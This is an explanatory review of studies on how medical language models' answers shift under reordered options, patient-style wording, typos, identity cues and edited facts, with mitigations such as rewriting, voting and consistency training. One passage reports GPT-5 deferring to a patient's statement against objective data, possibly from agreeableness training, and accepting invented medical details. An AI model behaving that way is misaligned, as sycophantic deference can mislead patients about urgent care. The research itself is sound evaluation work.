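A model's preference for a letter can change many of its answers when the options are reordered without lowering its average accuracy. The original order of most questions is arbitrary, so a model that favours A gets some extra questions right when the correct answer is A and some extra questions wrong when it isn't, both before and after reordering. Accuracy can therefore fall by a large amount only if there was something special about the original order.

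A fixed preference for certain letters cannot explain MedGemma's loss of 20 points. Such a preference would lower the score after reordering if correct answers were originally more common at the favoured letters. In the MedMCQA questions, the correct option was at A in 32.2% of cases, B in 25.1%, C in 21.4% and D in 21.3%. The largest loss would come from a model that was always right when the answer was at A or B and always wrong otherwise. It would score 57.3% in the original order and 50% after an even reshuffle, a loss of about 7 points.

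Some questions depend on the order of their options. An option such as "both A and B" stops making sense when the options are reordered, and a list of doses is easier to read from lowest to highest. Such questions would have to be very common to produce losses of 20 to 45 points. The two remaining explanations are that the model had memorised the correct letters or that the researchers' software scored the reordered questions incorrectly.

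### Signs of a scoring error

After a reshuffle, the software has to translate each letter back to the option it now stands for. If it marked the new answers against the old key instead, a model that chose the same artery as before would often be marked wrong. Its accuracy would be the same as that of a model that repeated its old letters and was marked correctly.

For MedGemma, either fault would give an expected accuracy of about 25% after a random reshuffle. If every option moved along by one place, none of the originally correct answers would still count as correct, but about a third of the 52.4% that were originally wrong would count as correct by luck, giving 17.5%. If only the wrong options changed places, accuracy would stay the same.

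| Reordering | Expected from either fault (%) | Reported for MedGemma-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 25 | 27.3 |
| All options move one place | 17.5 | 20.2 |
| All options move two places | 17.5 | 21.9 |
| Only wrong options change places | 47.6 | 47.6 |

The reported scores are close to these predictions, and two of them are below the 25% expected from random guessing. Another test by Sadanandan and Behzadan helps distinguish the two faults. They gave the model 1,000 questions with the options in four different orders, to combine its answers by voting, and this time they state that they translated the letters back. Accuracy for a single order averaged 45.1%. A model that repeated its letters would have scored about 25%, or 31% if one of the four orders was the original.

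A scoring error is therefore the more likely cause of MedGemma's large losses. The paper contains other errors. The text reports a drop of 8.9 points when only the wrong options change places, but the table reports none. According to another table, the model gave a different answer under each of five conditions for 16.9% of the questions, which is impossible with four options. The researchers have published their code, so others can check the scoring.

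Even then, MedGemma would be sensitive to order. If the letters went untranslated, the model gave the same letter 27.1% of the time after every option had moved one place, so it chose a different option in those cases. The voting test fits this, with an average agreement of 70% between orders. The true flip rate would then be well below the reported 59.1% but still high.

GPT-4o-mini's results are harder to explain. Either fault alone would again produce a score of about 25%. The 32.0% on MedQA is not far from that for 200 questions, but 42.5% and 41.0% are too high. Xu and colleagues interpret the losses as sensitivity to an option's position, but a model that mainly followed position could not have averaged 77% in the original order unless it had memorised the letters. For the commercial models in their audit, they stored only the answer letters, not the replies. Marking those letters again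 would reveal a faulty answer key, but nobody can check whether the software recorded the wrong letter for a reply that named the right disease.

### Model age, written reasoning and memory

The models' age and size do not explain the conflict. Qwen2.5-7B is also a small model from 2024, and its average accuracy did not fall. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (Wang, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) tested five larger models from 2024 on 100 questions about the physics of radiation treatment, with the answer options in five random orders. All five models averaged above 80%, and GPT-4o scored about 90%. The test did not include the original order, so it cannot rule out a small loss. A collapse like GPT-4o-mini's would have been obvious, although the questions were different and GPT-4o is the larger model.

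Written reasoning could make a model less dependent on letters. The model can first work out that the answer is the anterior ethmoidal artery and then find it on the list, a step it lacks if it must reply at once with a letter. Afrasyab's models could reason before answering, and those tested by Wang and colleagues could answer freely, while MedGemma had to reply with just a letter. But the standard prompt in the audit by Xu and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini still lost the most. None of these researchers tested the same model on reordered questions with and without written reasoning, so their results cannot isolate its effect.

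Memorisation is a plausible cause of the lost accuracy because most of these exams are public. A model that has memorised the letter of the correct option, rather than its content, would lose accuracy when that option moves. DeepSeek and Qwen lost no accuracy on average on question sets that included MedQA and MedMCQA, so reordering public questions does not always cause a loss. A proper test would reorder both public questions and comparable ones that no model could have seen, which none of these experiments did.

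Scoring is the easiest of the four explanations to check, because Afrasyab has released every model's answer to every question, along with the code for the MedGemma experiment.

### Consistency across seven versions of a question

Average accuracy can hide flips that cancel out. Cocchieri and colleagues therefore measure whether a model gives a stable answer to each question. They prepared seven versions of 3,154 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU:

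- the original question;
- the correct option moved to D;
- the options without letters;
- Roman numerals instead of letters;
- an instruction to choose the three incorrect options;
- the correct option replaced by "None of the provided options";
- the question without any options.

They define two scores:

- **ReCon** = (questions with the same choice in all seven versions) ÷ (all questions)
- **ReAcc** = (questions answered correctly in all seven versions) ÷ (all questions)

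If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question seven times, the question counts towards ReCon but not ReAcc. In the version where the model must choose the incorrect options, the option it leaves out counts as its answer.

GPT-5-mini, from 2025, answered about 90% of the ordinary questions correctly, but its ReAcc was only 58.0%. MedGemma-4B's ReAcc was 3.3%. ReAcc is strict because a question counts as correct only if the model answers all seven versions correctly. A model with 90% accuracy on each version would have a ReAcc of 0.9⁷, or 48%, if its mistakes were independent across versions, and 90% if it missed the same questions in every version.

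ReAcc also cannot exceed accuracy on the hardest version. GPT-5-mini scored above 80% on six of the seven versions and below 65% on the other. That one difficult format therefore accounts for most of the gap between 90% and 58%, and how much reordering the options contributed cannot be determined from the combined score.

The version that tests order always puts the correct option at D. A model that favours D would therefore score higher on it than on the original questions, and one that always answered D would score 100%. Researchers could separate a preference for D from medical knowledge by randomising the order of the options or by placing each option at each letter in turn.

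The version without options adds some measurement error because another language model matched each free-text answer to one of the original options. It agreed with human readers in 95.5% of 300 cases, but up to 10% of answers had no clear match. Cocchieri and colleagues write in one place that they excluded these answers from ReCon and in another that they counted them as inconsistent. Counting them as inconsistent could lower ReCon by several points even if the answers hadn't really changed.

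### How much order still matters for strong models

Reordering the options changes average exam accuracy by at most a few points for the strongest models tested in 2026. Afrasyab's MedQA results make a larger effect unlikely, at least when the models can reason before answering. The small losses on MedMCQA suggest that order may still matter on questions that are harder for the models. GPT-5's results without the image are consistent with this, since any effect of order appeared when the model lacked information it needed.

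Patients do not supply lettered options, so sensitivity to option order matters mainly for software that makes a model choose from a fixed list. If a different order made 2% of those choices wrong, it would affect 200 in 10,000 patients, probably those with the least clear symptoms.

Accuracy also stays the same when a model switches from one wrong option to another, though the switch could alter a patient's treatment. A better estimate of the effect of reordering would count every changed choice, then subtract the changes expected from asking the same question again without reordering. Afrasyab's published answers already allow the raw count.

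## Competing explanations for the changed answers

A model relies on surface patterns if its answers depend more on patterns in wording or format than on the clinical facts. Such a model is likely to change its advice when an irrelevant detail changes and to give the same advice when a decisive fact changes.

For the patient with two weeks of back pain, typos should not affect the advice, but new numbness between the legs and trouble passing urine should, because something may be pressing on the nerves at the base of the spine, which is an emergency. The table shows how four invented models would respond.

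| Invented model | Typos added, same facts | Numbness and urinary trouble added |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the clinical facts | Same advice | Changes to emergency care |
| Relies on surface patterns | Advice may change | Same advice |
| Reacts to any edit | Advice may change | Advice may change |
| Gives everyone the same advice | Same advice | Same advice |

Most experiments change only non-clinical details, such as spelling, tone, a social label or the order of options, and count how often the answer changes. They therefore cannot distinguish a model that ignores the clinical facts from one that reacts to any change in the prompt.

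### An audit that changed the clinical facts

In the August 2026 audit that included the reordering check on GPT-4o-mini, Xu and colleagues also changed the facts. They gave questions from four medical question sets to 11 downloadable models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, released between 2023 and early 2025. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer. The researchers then used simple rules to change the patient's age or sex, negate a finding ("reports fever" became "does not report fever") or reverse a word such as "mild" or "acute".

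One question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model wrote that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness" and chose acetazolamide again. This counts as a case where neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the edit. The table gives the results for all 10,615 answers to edited questions.

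| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | **72.9%** | 16.6% |

The 72.9% figure came from searching the reasoning for the new word. It rose to 74.3% when a model judged whether the reasoning used the new fact. Individual models ranged from 25.6% to 95.9%. Meditron-7B had the lowest figure, but it changed 61% of its answers, mostly without mentioning the new fact, so its low figure does not reflect careful reading.

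The strongest objection is that an unchanged answer is often correct. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither said the right answer had clearly changed. Doctors have also used acetazolamide to treat chronic mountain sickness, a separate illness that affects people who live at high altitude, and it is the best of the four options for that illness too. A model could account for the new word and still correctly give the same answer without mentioning the change.

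The 98.5% figure includes questions that a clinician called ambiguous, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. Both clinicians said "no shift" for only 60.4% of the questions. About a quarter of the sampled questions also had an irrelevant sentence added, which should never change the answer. Many edits produced poor medical text, and the stricter clinician rated 27% of the edited questions invalid. For example, the rule for changing ages could change a pregnant woman's age from 30 to 85.

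The 72.9% therefore includes both misreadings, such as writing "acute" after reading "chronic", and cases where there was no need to mention the edit in the reasoning, so it is not the share of decisive facts that the models ignored.

The flip rates for each type of edit are more informative. The next table averages them over nine of the models, excluding the two trained specifically for reasoning.

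| Edit to the question | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Delete a sentence from the case | 44% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | 29% |
| Negate a finding | 21% |
| Change the patient's age or sex | 17% |
| Reverse the severity | 15% |

Adding an irrelevant sentence changed answers about twice as often as reversing the severity, as would be expected if the models relied on surface patterns. But adding a sentence is a bigger edit than changing one word, and only 14% of the questions contained a severity word to reverse. Deleting a sentence, which is closer in size to adding one, changed more answers than adding one in eight of the nine models and equally many in Meditron, so the models evidently made some use of the case.

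Xu and colleagues also deleted or altered steps in the written reasoning and asked the models to continue. Accuracy barely changed in most models. This suggests that the written reasoning does not determine the answer. However, a model can use a clinical fact without writing it down.

### Tests in which the facts should change the advice

A cleaner test would change a fact so that clinicians agree on a new correct answer. *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* (2026) comes close by altering the patient's circumstances so that a different treatment becomes correct, then checking whether the model switches. It finds that accuracy on ordinary medical questions does not reliably predict whether a model will switch. The correct treatments come from a database of biomedical relations rather than clinical guidelines, so some may be wrong. In emergency triage, *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint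 and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models stick to the patient's main complaint when further evidence arrives.

Clinical facts affected the advice from ChatGPT Health. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the chatbot on 30 scenarios with and without measurements such as laboratory results. Adding the measurements raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9% overall, and from 34.4% to 95.3% among patients who could safely stay at home. For example, the chatbot told a man with a sore throat to see a doctor in 13 of 16 responses without the measurements, but in none of 16 when the message included a negative strep test and a normal white cell count.

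Measurements did not help in emergencies, where the chatbot recommended too little urgency in 47% of responses without them and 56% with them, a difference that could be chance. Adding normal blood test results, which do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, also removed a banner offering crisis help. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old man reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills, but in none when the message also included the results. The banner may come from separate safety software rather than the model that writes the advice. Either way, the same service can use clinical facts well in one case and respond to an irrelevant one in another.

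### Noise and altered cases

The simplest rival explanation for a changed answer is random variation, since a model can answer the same message differently each time. The MIT experiment ruled this out as the whole cause by resubmitting unedited messages, but many single examples have no such check. The ChatGPT Health test, for example, sent each version of a case only once. For one diabetic emergency, the chatbot recommended too little urgency in four of eight versions describing a Black patient and one of eight describing a white patient. If race had no effect, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 28% of the time.

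An edit may also have changed the medical case, which doctors can check by comparing the two versions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote 60 triage cases in a patient's voice, with instructions not to add or remove any fact. A physician found that eight rewrites had altered the urgency or the content. Four softened signs of urgency, and one added "I don't have labs". The researchers replaced all eight and report results on the corrected set.

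In an experiment without this check, one altered case in every seven or eight could produce a noticeable number of changed answers. Such cases cannot explain every change, because Gourabathina and colleagues found that models changed their advice even when the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same.

Removing a patient's identity can also remove medical information. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, includes a version of each case without the patient's name, gender or age. The paper warns that age is clinically relevant, so a different answer to this version could not be attributed to gender alone.

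### Tone and gender as evidence

A model might reasonably treat tone or gender as weak evidence about the illness. If so, the change in advice should match a real difference in risk and shrink when the message contains stronger evidence. This explanation is implausible for blank spaces and capital letters. A few stray spaces are not a symptom of a stroke, although sudden trouble with typing can be.

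*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested how models respond when a patient's statement contradicts objective data. GPT-5, from 2025, changed nine answers. In five of those cases, three other leading models all remained correct. A patient's statement is evidence, but GPT-5 apparently gave it too much weight. The researchers suggest that training a model to be agreeable may have caused this, but their test could not establish the cause.

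Wording could also affect advice by changing the model's guess about who is writing. A message with typos, for example, might suggest a patient with little education, and the model might then give different advice. Researchers could test this by adding the same identity, such as "I am a lawyer", to both the clean and misspelled messages. If the difference in advice disappears, the guess was probably responsible. The MIT experiment did not include this test, and its models' guesses about gender were barely better than chance.

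### How identity and answer format act inside a model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can copy activations from one text into another and see whether the answer changes. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues did this with OLMo-7B, a small open model, in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025). They could make the model describe a man instead of a woman by copying activations from the sentence "The patient is Male" into a request to describe someone with multiple sclerosis.

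They then took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and removed the words that revealed gender. With the "female" activations added, the model judged patients to be at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often than with the "male" ones. Stating the gender in words produced a gap of 3.6 points. This is good evidence that gender itself affected the answers, because the rest of each summary was identical. The effect may not be an error, because doctors diagnose depression more often in women. The result comes from one small model.

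Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied how two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model Google released in 2024, represent race. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into features that people can try to label. One feature responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, imprisonment and gunshot wounds. Only 4.3% of the hospital notes stated the patient's race, but the strength of this feature alone predicted race better than chance.

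When Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the feature, the share of patients the models judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening the features for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations named race as a reason. But the feature also responds to violence, so strengthening it may have introduced the idea of violence directly. The researchers also chose how much to strengthen the feature partly by how many "yes" answers resulted, so the size of the effect does not show how much race matters in ordinary use.

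Prompts can also indicate race indirectly. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) compares stated race or ethnicity with cues such as language and geography, and finds that they activate stereotype-related features to different degrees. None of these three studies traced the effect of a typo or an emotional phrase on a medical answer.

The required answer format can also matter. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) compared multiple-choice and free-text answers to the same 60 triage cases in two sizes of Gemma 3 and in Qwen3-8B, all small models from 2025. They also trained a simple classifier (a probe) to recognise emergencies from the models' activations. A probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

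| Model | Probe score at the case description | Probe score just before the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 |

All three models encoded information about urgency while processing the case. Just before the models chose an answer letter, features that respond to medical text were inactive and features tied to the answer instructions dominated. This fits the explanation that a model processes the case correctly but the answer format influences its choice.

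The evidence is inconclusive. Qwen still gave an acceptable answer in 75% of the multiple-choice cases, so information about urgency must have reached its answer in a way the probe missed. When the researchers altered features associated with the format in the smaller Gemma model, at most two of 60 answers changed, so those features may accompany the effect without causing it.

### Memorised questions and borderline cases

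Memorization could also explain why an answer stays the same after a fact changes. If Llama saw the mountain sickness question during training, most of the edited text would still match the original, and the model might repeat the answer it had memorized. Testing it on newly written questions would distinguish memorization from a general failure to use the facts. Answering from memory also relies on surface patterns, but it would not affect the advice given to a new patient whose message resembles no exam question.

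Borderline cases can make a small influence look large. Suppose a model recommends a visit whenever its score for a patient is above 50, and an edit to the text lowers every score by 3. Only patients with scores between 50 and 53 get different advice. That range might include 2% of patients in one sample and 20% in another, so the share of changed answers would differ tenfold even though the model is equally sensitive in both. Researchers can check for this by running the model repeatedly to estimate the probability of each recommendation, and by comparing borderline cases with clear ones.

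In the ChatGPT Health test, remarks from relatives who played down the symptoms raised the rate of changed advice from 3.3% to 13.3% in borderline cases but had no significant effect in clear ones. Of the 32 recommendations that changed after such a remark, the doctors still considered 30 acceptable. The comparison of answer formats by Fraile Navarro and colleagues is also consistent with this pattern. In 29 of the 35 instances where a model was right in only one of the two formats, its two recommendations were one step apart on a four-step scale of urgency.

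A changed answer is likely to do less harm in a borderline case, but the wording may still be harmful. If an edit consistently pushes the advice toward less care, borderline patients lose care that others with nearly identical symptoms receive.

### Misread replies

When a language model judges free-text replies, it may interpret the same advice differently from one reply to the next. Doctors can test for this by reading the replies without seeing the judge's labels. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges, and the two disagreed on 11.5% of the replies to messages in a patient's voice. A physician then labelled a sample chosen to include many difficult replies and agreed with at least one judge on 14 of 23.

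The physician reviewed 15 of the replies again, this time separating what the model had recommended from what it should have recommended. The physician agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended in all 15 cases, so most of the earlier disagreement was about the correct care rather than the meaning of the reply.

Converting advice into categories can also make it look worse than it was. In four emergency cases written in a patient's voice, six models appeared to recommend too little urgency in 50% of free-text replies but in only 21% of answers given as a single letter. All of those free-text replies recommended same-day care. The judges had to classify this as either "within 24–48 hours" or "emergency department now", and chose the less urgent category. Some of those patients may still have needed to go to hospital immediately, but the scale understated the urgency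 of the advice.

### Exam edits and message edits in the same models

Researchers have rarely tested the same models with edits to both the text and the answer options. In 2026, Gourabathina and colleagues used exam vignettes as well as patient messages, but they did not edit the answer options. Xu and colleagues edited both the text and the option order for GPT-4o-mini, but a scoring fault may have contributed to the collapse in its score after reordering.

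The 60 triage cases come closest. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models that were current in early 2026, varying both the wording of the case and the form of the answer. The original cases used precise clinical language in the first person. The table gives the percentage of answers within the acceptable range.

| Model | Original, letter | Patient's voice, letter | Original, free text | Patient's voice, free text |
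|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.7 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.8 | 85.8 | 79.2 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.8 | 87.5 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8 | 81.7 | 86.7 | 80.8 |
| All six | 81.8 | 84.4 | 80.6 | 78.7 |

Rewriting the cases in a patient's voice raised average accuracy by 2.6 points when the models answered with a letter and lowered it by 1.9 points when they answered in free text. If the patient's voice and the free-text format exposed the same weakness, a model that reacted strongly to one should also react strongly to the other. But Claude Opus 4.6 lost about eight points when it answered the original cases in free text, while the patient's voice hardly changed its accuracy when it answered with a letter. These comparisons are rough, because five points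 is only three of the 60 cases.

The answer format can greatly change the advice a model gives in a single case. In an earlier experiment by the same team, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for a patient with asthma in all 25 free-text answers but in none of the 25 answers given as a multiple-choice letter. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 25 free-text answers and 4 letter answers. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

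The small models' sensitivity to option order was also separate from their sensitivity to wording. On multiple-choice questions, Gemma 3 12B scored 81.7% whether the case was in structured or patient-style language, but reordering the options lowered its score by about three points. Reordering raised the smaller Gemma's accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its 71.7% in free text. In the original order, it had often chosen a visit within weeks for patients who needed one within two days. A model's score on reordered options is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle a patient's wording.

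### Newer models and reasoning models

Newer models are steadier than older ones under only some edits. Reordering the answer options in MedQA questions barely affected the four 2026 models that Afrasyab tested. But Omar and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same emergency cases and social labels as GPT-4o and found no improvement, and GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures. GPT-5 also accepted or elaborated on an invented medical detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

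Newer models are better at rejecting a list of wrong options, but the wording of the option to reject them still matters. Guo and colleagues took difficult cases from the medical journal JAMA and replaced the correct answer with "None of the Above". GPT-5.2 chose it about 50% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. When the replacement was "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose it only 25% of the time. A model might reasonably treat the two phrases differently, since "None of the Above" rejects the other options and "I don't know" expresses uncertainty, but every other option was wrong in both versions.

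In the same tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning made the 17 models better on average at choosing "None of the Above", by 2.4 to 8.5 points depending on the exam. But it lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 10 to 13 points on questions that included the correct answer.

Training a model to reason at length does not guarantee consistent answers either. The audit by Xu and colleagues included two reasoning models built on Llama-3.1-8B, so they can be compared with the original model.

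| Model | Neither reasoning nor answer registered the edit | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9% | 15.2% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, trained for medical reasoning | 79.5% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version, trained for general reasoning | 50.9% | 43.3% |

The DeepSeek version changed its answer almost three times as often as the original Llama. This may not be an improvement, because the original answer was still defensible after most of the edits, and in most cases where the answer changed, the reasoning did not include the new fact.

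The triage comparison of six models is the best available evidence on how current systems respond to the way patients write. Their average accuracy rose or fell by less than three points when only the wording changed, but an average can hide changed answers in individual cases. The rewrites also kept the spelling and layout tidy. None of these experiments tested a model released in 2026 on patient messages with added typos, extra whitespace or dramatic language, so we don't know how large the MIT effect is in current chatbots.

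## Methods for making the advice less sensitive

A company that runs a medical chatbot can rewrite the patient's message before the model answers it, combine several answers, retrain the model or add instructions to the prompt. Rewriting and retraining have produced the clearest improvements, but researchers tested them on exam cases and X-ray questions, not on messages from patients asking whether to see a doctor.

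### Cleaning the message

The simplest kind of cleaning is spelling correction. Software compares each word with a dictionary and replaces unknown words with the closest match, so "docter" becomes "doctor". This should fix many ordinary typos, but no published medical experiment seems to have tested it alone. A dictionary check misses typos that are real words, such as "on fever" for "no fever", and it can change a misspelled drug name into the name of a different drug.

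A language model can also restate the whole message in neutral terms. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) tested this on 1,000 MedQA cases. A Gemini model retold each case three times, as a clinician, as a patient with money worries, and as a patient who talks about family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. Twelve downloadable models from 2024 and 2025, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, then answered the exam questions.

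In rewriting, the model first turns the patient's account into a short case in medical language, keeping every symptom, denial and number but dropping money worries, emotion and metaphor. It then answers from the rewrite without seeing the original. Fact extraction is similar, except that the model first fills in a form with fields such as symptoms, medications and test results.

The table gives average accuracy for 11 of the 12 models because the twelfth rarely produced a usable rewrite. Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the columns because of rounding.

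| Method | Clinician's voice (%) | Patients' voices (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5 | 54.7 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's voice | 63.2 | 54.7 | 8.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6 | 58.6 | 9.0 |
| Instruction and reasoning together | 66.3 | 58.7 | 7.7 |
| Fact extraction | 56.4 | 51.5 | 4.9 |
| Rewriting | 63.3 | 58.6 | 4.7 |

Rewriting made the models more accurate on the patients' versions and halved the accuracy gap with the clinician's version. Extraction narrowed the gap just as much, but only because accuracy fell more on the clinician's version than on the patients'. The extracted forms preserved about 72% to 80% of the facts, while the rewrites preserved 96% from the clinician's version and 81% to 84% from the patients'.

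In one case, a man with Pick's disease, a form of dementia, says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of the 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes hallucinations, and two chose Pick's disease. After the case was rewritten, eight chose Pick's disease.

Rewriting also caused new mistakes. Out of 100 cases in a patient's voice, the models answered about 55 correctly without rewriting. Rewriting turned roughly 11 of those correct answers into errors and corrected about 15 wrong ones. About a third of the rewrites of patients' accounts stated an age the patient had not given, and half of these invented ages were at least eight years off. Some rewrites also contained invented test results or doses.

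In this test, the patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinician's and usually included extra medical details, so the patient's voice may not explain the whole gap. Part of the improvement came from the second step, which gave the model the exam's wording of the question. In 207 cases where both patients' versions already contained that wording, rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 in the rest.

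### What cleaning can remove

The way a patient writes can be a symptom. *Aphasic Dystextia as Presenting Feature of Ischemic Stroke in a Pediatric Patient* (Lakhotia, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2016) describes a 17-year-old girl who woke up with a clumsy right hand and could not speak in coherent sentences. When her mother asked her to send a text message instead, she wrote a message that included the words "couldn't drive right it's something is wrong is". A scan showed that she had had a stroke. Autocorrection was on and every word in the message was a real one, so correcting the spelling would not have hidden the problem, but it would have been lost if the message had been restated as, for example, "the patient has difficulty using her right hand".

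Worry can also be useful information. Hospitals use early warning scores to notice when a child is getting worse, and these scores can include a parent's concern alongside the child's vital signs, according to *Parents' experiences and perceptions*. Removing the patient's gender discards a medical fact, and accuracy fell when the MIT team did this.

One way to limit these losses is to give the model both the original and the cleaned version. When Singh and colleagues gave the model the patient's account together with the extracted facts, accuracy on the patients' versions was 56.1%, higher than with a direct answer but lower than with rewriting. They did not test the original together with a full rewrite.

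### Asking several times and voting

Another method is to ask the same question in several wordings and use the most common answer. Suppose the patient with back pain can safely stay at home, and a model answers "home" to three of five rewordings of the message and "visit" to the other two. The service would advise staying at home.

The next table shows how often a majority is right if each answer is independent and has the same chance of being right.

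| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Voting reduces random mistakes as long as the model is right more often than wrong. In the last row, a feature shared by all the versions, such as a dramatic tone, has made the wrong answer more likely than the right one, so extra votes make the result worse. Voting can therefore increase the effect of wording. If a dramatic tone lowers the chance of correct advice from 80% to 40%, the difference is 40 points with a single answer but 62 points with five votes.

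The 2026 comparison with physicians shows this limitation. GPT-4o lost about 10 points when the text used colourful language, even though Gourabathina and colleagues took a majority vote. They submitted identical text three times, so the tone influenced every vote. Including answers to neutral rewordings in the vote might have helped.

Rewording doesn't help if the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, gave five small models 200 MedQA questions, each phrased five ways. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 (2024) gave the same wrong answer to all five phrasings of 77 questions.

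Voting works best when the answers are independent. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of combining answers on 1,272 MedQA questions. Voting over five separate answers raised accuracy from 82.9% to 86.3% for Qwen3-32B (2025), from 90.9% to 91.7% for Llama-3.3-70B (2024) and from 66.8% to 71.5% for Llama-3.1-8B (2024). In the other method, three copies of a model answered, read a summary of one another's analyses and answered again. This method was 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points less accurate than voting, although the smallest difference could be due to chance.

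Discussion also made agreement less informative. When all three copies agreed both before and after the discussion, they were right 81% to 94% of the time, compared with 58% to 63% when they agreed only after an initial split of two to one. A service that wants to send doubtful cases to a doctor should therefore count the votes before any discussion.

### Voting across option orders

When a question has fixed options, the service can change their order between votes. In the earlier example, a model rated two options 45 and 40 on content but favoured whichever was at A. If two much weaker options are added and each of the four takes a turn at A, the second option wins only when it is at A. The first wins the other three rounds, and so wins the vote. The model still favours A in every round, but each option benefits once.

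Medprompt, a prompting method from 2023, made shuffling the answer options well known in medical AI. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's three parts: finding similar solved questions to use as examples, having the model write out its reasoning, and shuffling the options several times and taking the most common answer. With these, a general model matched or beat specially trained medical models on standard exams, but that result doesn't show how much the shuffling contributed.

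Yuan and colleagues tested shuffling separately. Seven downloadable models from 2024 read 1,268 short descriptions of seizures and estimated how likely each of seven brain regions was to be the source. Each model answered five times, with the regions listed either in the same order every time or in a new order each time. The researchers then took the median estimate for each region.

They scored the models with weighted F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed and false identifications and gives more weight to common regions. Shuffling raised the scores of four models by 0.5 to 4.4 points and lowered the scores of two others by less than a point. The score of the seventh, Phi-4, fell from 52.5 to 41.7.

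The paper doesn't explain Phi-4's drop, but the fixed order may have been helping the model. The temporal lobe was the correct answer in 56% of cases and comes first in the paper's list of regions. If it also came first in the prompt, a model that tended to pick the first item would have lost points when the order changed.

### Training for consistent answers

Researchers can also train a model to give the same answer to different wordings. No published study seems to have done this with reworded patient messages. The closest medical example is *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), which trained MedGemma-4B (2025) on 500 pairs of yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" and "Does this show a pneumothorax?" (a pneumothorax is a collapsed lung).

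Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. Let p be the probability that the model answers "yes" to the first wording and q the probability for the second. The loss is the sum of two parts:

- **Consistency loss** = ½ × (p − q) × [ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) − ln(q ÷ (1 − q))]
- **Accuracy loss** = −ln(probability of the correct answer to the first wording) − ln(the same for the second)

The next table shows why both parts are necessary.

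| Invented model | Consistency loss | Accuracy loss if "yes" is correct | Accuracy loss if "no" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% "yes" to one wording, 40% to the other | 0.36 | 1.14 | 2.12 |
| 99% "yes" to every question | 0 | 0.02 | 9.21 |

When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma for consistency alone, it learned to answer "yes" to every question, which made it perfectly consistent but useless. When they used both parts of the training objective, flipped answers fell from 23 to 7 in 158 questions, and correct answers fell only from 133 to 130.

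The improvement partly carried over to 250 questions about X-rays from a Spanish collection, where the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. The 7.8% and 69.4% figures do not correspond to whole numbers of questions, so they may be averages of several runs.

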